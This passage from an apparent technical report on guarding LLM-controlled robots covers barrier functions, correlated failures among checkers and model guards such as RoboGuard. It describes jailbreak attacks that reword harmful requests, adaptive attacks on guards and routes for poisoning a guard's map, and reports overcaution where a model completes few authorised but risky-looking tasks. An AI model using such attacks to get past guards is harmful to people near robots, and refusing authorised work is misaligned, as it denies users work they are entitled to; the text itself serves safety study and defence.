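A slow check and a fast layer work well together if the slow check approves a movement subject to limits that the fast layer can enforce. For example, the model could approve moving a sharp bracket at up to 0.3 metres per second, as long as nothing comes within half a metre. The model uses its understanding of the bracket to choose these limits, and the controller can enforce them without any information about the bracket. The controller should let them tighten its own fixed limits but never loosen them, because otherwise a mistake by the model could weaken the protection.

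### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes control away from the AI altogether. A control barrier function makes it possible to correct the command instead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x, which includes its position and speed, so that h is zero or positive in every safe state. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. Each command u must then satisfy

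ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the machine is far from the boundary, only more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it is there. A machine that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves the set. If noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside, the same condition drives it back.

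A safety filter takes the AI's command, u_AI, and finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖² while satisfying the condition. If u_AI already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest possible correction.

Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from a virtual wall in front of the worker's bench. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres and α(h) = 2h the maximum approach speed in metres per second, which is 0.4 at this distance. If the LLM's command would move the gripper towards the wall at 0.6 metres per second and sideways at 0.4, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 5 centimetres the filter allows an approach speed of only 0.1 metres per second, and at the wall it allows no further approach.

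This version ignores that a heavy arm can't change speed instantly. Ames and colleagues show how to build a better h from an evasive manoeuvre. For each state, they calculate how the manoeuvre would unfold and set h to the smallest clearance along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking, h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left after an emergency stop. A Simplex switch with the same brakes would use the same boundary. Yang, Islam and colleagues connect the two approaches directly in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, where they use a related kind of proof to find the recoverable region for a switch.

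The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on what happens near the boundary. A filter lets the work continue, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter can also introduce chattering, which is rapid back-and-forth correction. There may also be no command that satisfies every limit. *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics* (Liang) proposes running a filter on a small controller in the robot, below an LLM planner that can only call registered skills within declared ranges. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the robot slows down, holds its position or makes an emergency stop.

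### Objections to relying on a simple checker

Both methods need a correct safe set, which depends on the plant model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged machine no longer behaves as the model predicts. If worn brakes or an unusually heavy bracket halved the arm's deceleration, the arm would need 20 centimetres to stop instead of 10, and the switch would act too late every time. Chemical processes typically lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment, according to Foo. An arm is an easier case, because a technician can measure its stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load.

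A more serious objection for AI systems is that the checker also has to know the current state. If h uses a distance from the same camera as the LLM, glare can defeat both, because the mathematics then starts from a wrong number. Wan and colleagues show that no algorithm can fully compensate for poor sensor data. They prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

In the factory cell, ᾱ would limit the chance of approving a movement across the bench when the worker is there, and β would limit the chance of refusing it when the bench is empty. The third number, δ, measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If glare reduces δ to 0.1 and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of a wrong approval, the check must be allowed to refuse at least 89 percent of harmless movements. The designers can add a sensor that glare does not affect, or they can restrict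 the arm to movements that are safe in both situations, such as very slow ones.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) applies the first approach to an automated delivery vehicle. The monitor calculates a danger zone from the vehicle's speed and steering angle and looks for obstacles there directly in the data from its lidar, a laser scanner. It also measures how sharp the camera images are and treats blurred ones as invalid. This sharpness test would detect a dirty lens, but it can't detect when the driving software misinterprets a sharp image.

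Many hazards, such as handing someone a knife, have no useful barrier function h. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about vehicles. Existing filters mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on the road, so a command can pass them and still leave the vehicle unable to complete its mission. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a trade-off between broad coverage and strong enforcement. A designer could write a barrier function that forbids handing sharp objects to children, but a perception model would have to supply the labels "sharp" and "child", and the guarantee would be only as good as those labels.

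The last objection is that a cautious checker stops useful work. Worst-case assumptions about acceleration, load and sensor error all shrink the region in which the AI may act. Jäger and colleagues explain that a Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the safe one. They recover some of that freedom by calculating the region for the current context and switching between several safe controllers. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they injected faults. For the arm, a designer could use the measured load instead of the heaviest one, but the checker would then depend on another sensor.

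### Are three layers structurally required?

A system needs more than one kind of check if fast checks can't assess what a command means and slow checks can't finish before the deadline. Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe LLM agents require at least three layers, each with an explicit contract. The contract states what the layer assumes about its input and what it guarantees, with some probability, about its output. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

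In the paper's example, an LLM sends a care robot to check on residents in three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer, which can use a control barrier function, stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

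The argument starts from when the information for each check becomes available. Someone must authorise a plan before the robot acts, because physical actions are often irreversible. Checking whether the surroundings are suitable requires sensor data that do not exist when the user gives the instruction. Checking whether the movement is safe requires data on the robot's actual path, which does not exist until it moves. The paper concludes that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either omits one of these checks or contains the three stages in a hidden form.

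The argument about time is convincing, and the braking formula supports it, but the case for exactly three layers is weaker. The paper requires the authorisation check to use only information from before the robot observes anything. Irreversibility is a reason to check before the robot acts, but looking through a camera is harmless. One check just before the movement could read both the instruction and the images, and a second could run during the movement. This would be better for the knife, because whether the robot should hand it over depends on who is there. The paper's answer is that such a combined check still works in stages internally, so it contains a hidden boundary. By that definition, almost any successful two-layer design would count as a three-layer one, which makes the claim very hard to disprove. The more practical reason for separate layers is that an auditor can test each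 of them.

The system is safe only if all three layers' guarantees hold, because a strong layer can't make up for a weak one. The probabilities of success therefore multiply. With the paper's illustrative figures, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one run in seven would violate at least one guarantee.

One of the paper's formulas is also wrong. It is meant to give a lower bound on safety by adding the three layers' probabilities of success, subtracting 2, and adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. In the example this gives 0.830, which is higher than the paper's exact value of 0.826. The formula is an upper bound because it counts as safe the runs in which all three layers fail. A certifier who used it as a minimum would overstate the system's safety, most of all when a shared model makes all the layers fail together. Leaving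 out the pairs gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.770 in the example.

The paper also acknowledges that three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control loops, and that its contracts do not prevent a layer from blocking everything. Updating the LLM requires re-estimating every layer's probabilities. Wan and colleagues' guarantee survives any change of model because it applies to a different kind of check. A limit that engineers calculate from braking distances holds for every command, so a new model can't weaken it. The error rate of a check that judges the meaning of plans depends on the plans it receives, so it may rise if a new model produces plans that are harder to judge.

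## Experiments on whether separately built checkers fail together

Only measurement can show how often two separately built checks miss the same commands. The earliest measurements concern ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing slats and flaps, and some Swedish railway signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Supporters expected separate teams to rarely make the same mistake.

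### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the best-known test of that expectation, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it produced 241 true-or-false results, including that decision. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed from that of a well-tested reference program.

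The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, including two on which eight failed together. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed on all of those tests, although the expected overlap by chance was less than one test.

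About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them.

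### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading developer of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They called the programs casual classroom work and the 200 tests inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests.

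The critics also thought the task too small to allow much diversity. The specification was six pages, compared with 64 in a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to Knight and Leveson, the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA team had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting its programs. But programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and the team had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently. When NASA researchers ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's, they also rejected independence.

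Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no result has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a robot arm can often stop safely when its programs disagree, so the objection matters more for a robot than it did for the original experiment. It doesn't apply to a pair of safety checks, however, because a check can only allow or refuse a command, and two checks that both miss a dangerous one always give the same wrong answer.

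Separate versions still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three voting programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about one eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that separate versions are useless. Most of their programmers had less than a year of experience outside university.

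### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Programs can fail together even if their authors never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with a probability of θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

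E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, meaning that half of all programs fail on it, and no program fails on the other 99. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of hard inputs, so the true rate is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. Adding the second program only halves the number of failures, because the first fails only on hard inputs, where the second has an even chance of failing too. This corresponds to a beta factor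 of about 0.5, far above the values for valves and sensors.

Adding more programs to a voting system reduces failures, but more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, for one assumed spread of difficulty across inputs with an average failure rate of 0.0002, a system needs 17 programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs. If the programs failed independently, it would need five. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding programs makes the system more likely to fail because the majority is usually wrong.

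The model describes an average over randomly chosen programs, so a particular pair may do better. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate for methods A and B is then

E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and close to zero if the difficulties are unrelated. It can also be negative, and then the two methods fail together less often than independence predicts. Different suppliers or programming languages therefore help only if they change which inputs are hard.

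### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million main tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

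Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, more than half of all the failures came from a single bad program, which any two correct programs can outvote. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, mostly on around 419 tests each, about as many as a typical faulty program failed on its own.

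*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. This is a concern for robot guardrails that use the same model to plan and to check. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so an average over ordinary inputs can make a pair of programs look more independent than it is in extreme conditions.

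### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When a language model is the check, it judges commands directly instead of running a program it wrote earlier. The large studies closest to this case use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

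Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, accounting for their confidence in each answer, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models had more similar errors, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

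For a safety check, the important figure is how often both models miss a danger. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express it in terms of the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the misses, ρ:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The following results apply these correlations to the factory cell, where the first check misses 10 percent of dangerous commands.

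| Second check | Its miss rate | Correlation | Commands that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same model family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than one from a different family. Using a different family also had little measured benefit, lowering the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one classifier but raising it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Choosing a different developer is therefore reasonable, but it does not justify treating the two checks as independent.

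The evidence on capability is less consistent. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures when writing code, the opposite of the trend on multiple-choice questions, so the effect may depend on the task. Higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. Suppose better models reduce each check's miss rate from 10 to 2 percent, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of dangerous commands that both miss falls from 3.7 to 1.0 percent, but the second check now catches only about half of what the first one misses, down from almost two thirds.

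Models in larger panels also fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. Nine models with a ρ of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

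A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a vote cannot identify which one. A safety system could use more of that knowledge by stopping the machine whenever any model objects, although this would cause more spurious trips.

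### When one model judges another

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another's work, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

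Shared mistakes also affect safety calculations. If a company uses a second model to decide which commands its reviewing model should have refused, the measured miss rate will leave out mistakes that both models make. The company needs correct answers from another source, such as people who inspect the scene or a simulator that records every collision.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test for shared errors when the correct answers are unknown. They give two models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, and count how often both models accept both statements. In the factory cell, the statements could be "the bench is empty" and "someone is at the bench". Two models that accept both must share an error. But the test misses the error if both models consistently describe an occupied bench as empty, because they don't contradict themselves. On three datasets, typically 8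 to 37 percent of the outputs on which two models agreed were false, but the test could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

### A model paired with a pressure switch

None of these experiments paired a model with a physically different check. The programs all received the same numbers, and the models all received the same text. A mechanical pressure switch responds to the pressure itself rather than to numbers or text. It opens a contact when the pressure moves a diaphragm or piston far enough, and it can fail because of corrosion, a blocked pipe or a wrong setting.

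The model of difficulty gives good reason to expect that the covariance between a language model's failures and a switch's failures should be close to zero, because a misleading sentence makes a command harder for the language model to judge but doesn't make the switch more likely to stick. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the paper on the NASA experiment, similarly distinguishes hardware, where failures from physical wear are generally independent, from software, where design faults may not be.

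That remains an expectation, and the earlier estimate of one missed command in 5,500 years with the light curtain depends on it. A model and a switch can still fail for the same reason, for example if the model and the technician who sets the switch both rely on documents that give the wrong maximum pressure.

Measuring directly how often both checks fail together would take many trials. If the model misses 10 percent of dangerous commands and the switch fails 1 percent of the time, independent failures would coincide on one in 1,000 dangerous commands. Engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is no higher. It would be more practical to use a test rig to introduce suspected shared causes, such as a wrong figure in the documents or a failing power supply, and count how often each one makes both checks fail.

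## Experiments with AI models as the check

Developers can train a robot's AI planning model to refuse dangerous requests, or have a second model review its plans before the robot carries them out. Both checks can take the purpose of a command into account, which a pressure switch or a speed limit can't. Experiments since 2025 have measured how often such checks miss a danger and how much a second model helps.

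### Refusal trained into the acting model

Trained refusal adds the least overhead of any check because it needs no extra component and takes almost no extra time. It also has all the planner's information, but anything that misleads the planner also misleads the check.

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plan the actions of a wheeled robot and asked it for harmful behaviour, such as driving into a person. It complied with only 1.3 percent of plain requests, but with 92.3 percent when an automated attack reworded them to get around its training. Newer models resist such attacks much better. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 99.5 percent on Google DeepMind's own test of resistance to disguised requests, although the two tests used different attacks.

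Models also refuse less reliably when their input includes tool specifications, the descriptions of the functions they can call. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) analyses why. A model needs these descriptions to control a machine, so a developer who measures refusals only in conversation may overestimate how reliably the model will refuse when it controls a robot.

Models make the opposite error too. *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns each task for a software agent into four versions, varying whether it looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5 percent of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7 percent of the authorised tasks that looked risky. If the same completion rate held in the factory cell, and 50 of its 5,000 daily commands were authorised but looked risky, perhaps because the bracket was sharp, the model would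 fail to carry out about 36 of them a day. The staff would then have a strong reason to weaken its instructions.

### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard to protect robots against reworded requests. It sits in the orchestration layer and tests every plan before the robot carries it out. Its language model receives general safety rules, a description of the robot's functions, and a map of the surroundings, but never the user's request. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

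The map lists places and objects and how they connect. It might record that the robot can drive from region 7 to region 8 and that a person is next to region 8. The guard model reasons step by step about what each rule means on this map, then writes the result in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. A constraint to stay out of region 8 looks like this:

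G(¬goto(region_8))

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". The instructions to the guard model also suggest a form for places that the robot must not obstruct:

G(goto(exit) → F(¬goto(exit)))

F means "eventually", so a robot that goes to the exit must later leave it.

The rest of RoboGuard is ordinary software. An algorithm combines the constraints into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton processes the plan one action at a time and changes state after each. If it finishes in an accepting state, the plan satisfies every constraint and goes to the robot. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the plan and returns only the safety constraints, and the robot can satisfy any that only forbid a movement by standing still.

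Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a safe plan, meaning one consistent with the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover how the guard model interprets the rules. If that model fails to account for someone using a hammer as a weapon, the automaton will approve a plan to find one. The logic also has limits. The constraint about the exit contains no deadline, so a robot that blocks the exit for an hour and then drives away satisfies it. LTL also cannot naturally express braking distances, and the paper acknowledges that another formal language may be needed where the robot's dynamics matter.

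### What the tests of RoboGuard found

The tests covered seven harmful behaviours: setting off a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, searching for a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a forbidden area, spying on a person, and driving into a person. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor environments, which gave 210 trials for each type of attack and more than 1,500 overall. The simulated trials used maps of real places, with regions and objects added or removed at random.

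| How the harmful request reached the planner | Success without the guard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed misleading text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that learns the guard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the guard's constraints | not tested | 3.8% |
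| The same, with access to both | not tested | 5.2% |

In the third row, the guard let through about 2.5 percent of the dangerous plans that would otherwise have succeeded (2.3 ÷ 92.3). A probability of failure on demand of 0.025 would fall in the SIL 1 band, but the figure applies only to these attacks.

The guard also held up fairly well against attackers who could adapt, probably in part because it writes its constraints without reading the plan. Wan and colleagues propose a similar remedy for repeated attempts, which is to decide what is allowed before looking at any proposal. Rewording a request can change the plan but not the constraints, so the attacker has to find a gap that is already there. The automated attack had five rounds to do so, and a more patient attacker might find more gaps.

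The guard model stopped more attacks when it reasoned step by step before writing its constraints. On maps of the office building, attacks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time against the full guard and 12.8 percent without the reasoning. Increasing the randomness of the model's output raised the rate to 25.7 percent without reasoning but had no effect on the guard that reasoned. Shortening the reasoning to speed up the check could therefore triple the number of dangerous plans that get through. The full check uses one model query and about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

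The rules are easy to change. Ravichandran and colleagues rewrote them for a disaster-response robot and a construction robot, and tested two harmful behaviours for each robot. The attack success rate fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent, with one unsafe result.

On a real Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. Even if the trials were independent, 35 without a failure would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 8 percent. In one trial, the planner had instructions to find a person and drive into them, but the map was still empty, so the guard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot had mapped a person, the guard added a constraint that kept it away. The guard's protection therefore depends on how current the map is.

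### How independent the guard is

The planner and the guard both ran on GPT-4o and used the same map, so they were hardly separate by the usual list of shared components. They were independent because the attacks worked through the wording of the request, which the guard was not allowed to read. This explains how the guard could fail only about one time in 40 when the planner, running on the same model, failed more than nine times in ten.

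The restriction does not protect against errors already in the model or the map. If GPT-4o does not recognise a leaking drum as a hazard, the planner may send the robot past it and the guard will write no constraint to stop it. Evidence that language models share many of their errors suggests this could happen often. If the map omits the worker one time in 20, no guard that relies on the map can catch more than 95 percent of the movements that endanger the worker, however good its model is.

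The experiment provides little evidence about such accidental errors, because every harmful trial began with a request for harm. Even the plain requests produced a dangerous plan in only about three of 210 trials, too few to show whether the planner and the guard tend to fail together. A better test would give the robot harmless errands in places with hazards that are hard to recognise.

The map may also give an attacker an indirect route to the guard. One of the planner's functions asks a vision model about an object and can add information to the map, which the guard then reads. Ravichandran and colleagues say their method requires an accurate map and warn that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. Locating people with a separate sensor would address this weakness better than switching the guard to another developer's model.

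### What a guard loses by not reading the request

A carpenter and an attacker may both ask the robot to find a hammer. RoboGuard receives the same map and the same rules in both cases, so it has to allow both requests or refuse both. The robot completed every safe task in the experiment, such as finding a place to sit or counting the chairs, but none of these tasks required a dangerous object. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how often RoboGuard would block legitimate work.

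*AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a reviewer that takes the opposite approach. Before each of an agent's tool calls is executed, the reviewer reads the task history, the tool descriptions and the proposed action, then judges whether the call is safe. Under its instructions, a sensitive tool or a suspicious earlier event does not by itself make an action unsafe, but an action is unsafe if, for example, it exceeds what the user authorised or relies on compromised evidence. Such a reviewer could allow the carpenter to be given the hammer, and it might avoid many of the needless failures that *AgentBoundary* found. However, the history can contain an attacker's text, so the reviewer is exposed to manipulation that RoboGuard's model is shielded from.

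Designers could combine a shielded guard, which would set limits that nothing in the conversation can loosen, with a reviewer that has access to the history and would look for misuse within those limits. Together they would refuse more legitimate commands than either alone, so this arrangement suits machines for which a refusal does little harm.

### SAFER: a second model that gives advice

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which a second language model reviews a plan for hazards and missing steps. It might flag that a drone is due to land on a counter where a robot arm is still working. The planner then revises its own plan, so the review is closer to advice than to a veto, and a planner that misinterpreted the advice could repeat the mistake.

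Khan and colleagues tested SAFER on 40 tasks for teams of up to three robots. Another language model used 15 criteria to count the safety violations in each plan.

| Planner and reviewer | Average violations per task | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a reviewer | 34.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o with SAFER | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-r1 with SAFER | 7.8 | 19.3 |

With GPT-4o, the reviewer reduced violations by 47 percent. The paper also reports a 77.5 percent reduction for DeepSeek-r1, a model trained to reason at length, when used with a reviewer, but the baseline for that figure is GPT-4o without one. The effect of the reviewer therefore can't be separated from that of a better planner without results for DeepSeek-r1 on its own.

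The violation counts are also uncertain. Even with SAFER, GPT-4o's plans had more than one violation per step, so the judge either counted many minor faults or found the plans very poor. Khan and colleagues write that they saw no sign of the judge favouring its own plans, but they report no comparison with human ratings. If the judge and the reviewer miss the same hazards, the measured improvement will be too large.

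SAFER's treatment of movement is more promising. The reviewing model also writes constraints, such as that a robot must stay away from users, and software turns these into control barrier functions, which correct the robot's movements many times a second. In a demonstration with two robot arms, a person approached while one arm was reaching for a can, and the arm moved back. This protection did not depend on the language model detecting the person, because the controller got the person's position from a tracking system and a special helmet. It would therefore not have worked for someone without a helmet.

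### Developers' tests of physical safety

Google DeepMind tests what its models know about physical danger with a benchmark series named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the series, argues that robot safety research had mostly focused on avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Models that understand scenes and language can cause harm in many other ways.

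*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, whose scenarios are based on the records of American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. Human raters supplied the correct answers. The leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury from a written description with an average accuracy of 92.3 percent, but the best score for judging whether an action would make the situation safer or more dangerous was 74 percent. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

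The models thus did best on written descriptions of danger, while a check on a robot has to judge actions in scenes that it sees through a camera. Timing was a problem too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, in which an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres. (Google's models had also generated the scenarios and videos, which may have given Gemini an advantage.)

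The models did worst when they had to respect the limits of a particular robot. For example, a model might be told that its robot can lift no more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may pick up. The models chose a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper were especially difficult. Reasoning more before answering helped, particularly for small models, which otherwise tended to do worse than large ones. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 examples of careful reasoning about such limits, and it broke fewer of them than any of the major models.

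Scores have risen quickly since then. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the results from the chart Google DeepMind published in July 2026.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was only about four months older than ER 2. Such a large change in that time means that an estimate of a model's miss rate can go out of date within months, and an update could make the rate worse as well as better. A score of 93 percent leaves 7 errors in 100. If every error were a missed person, the probability of failure on demand would be 0.07, but some may be false alarms, and the single score does not separate the two.

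Speed is also a limitation. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2's estimate of when a key event occurs in a video is off by 0.96 seconds on average. Utomo notes that the streaming version accepts at most one image per second. If a person stepped in front of the arm just after one image, the gripper could travel a metre before the next.

The newest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer than the earlier ones to testing a safety check. According to Parada, it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is especially useful because a reviewer that can only allow or refuse has to guess in doubtful cases. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or determine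 what a given robot may do at a given site. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that simulators reset the scene after each attempt, so a good result in simulation does not show that a robot could recover from a mistake in the physical world.

### Hazards that only a model can recognise

Model checks have these weaknesses, but some hazards cannot be detected by any layer below the model. The simplest case is a harmless movement with a dangerous object. A robot arm handing hot coffee to a child may follow the same path, at the same speed and with the same force, as one handing a cup of water to an adult.

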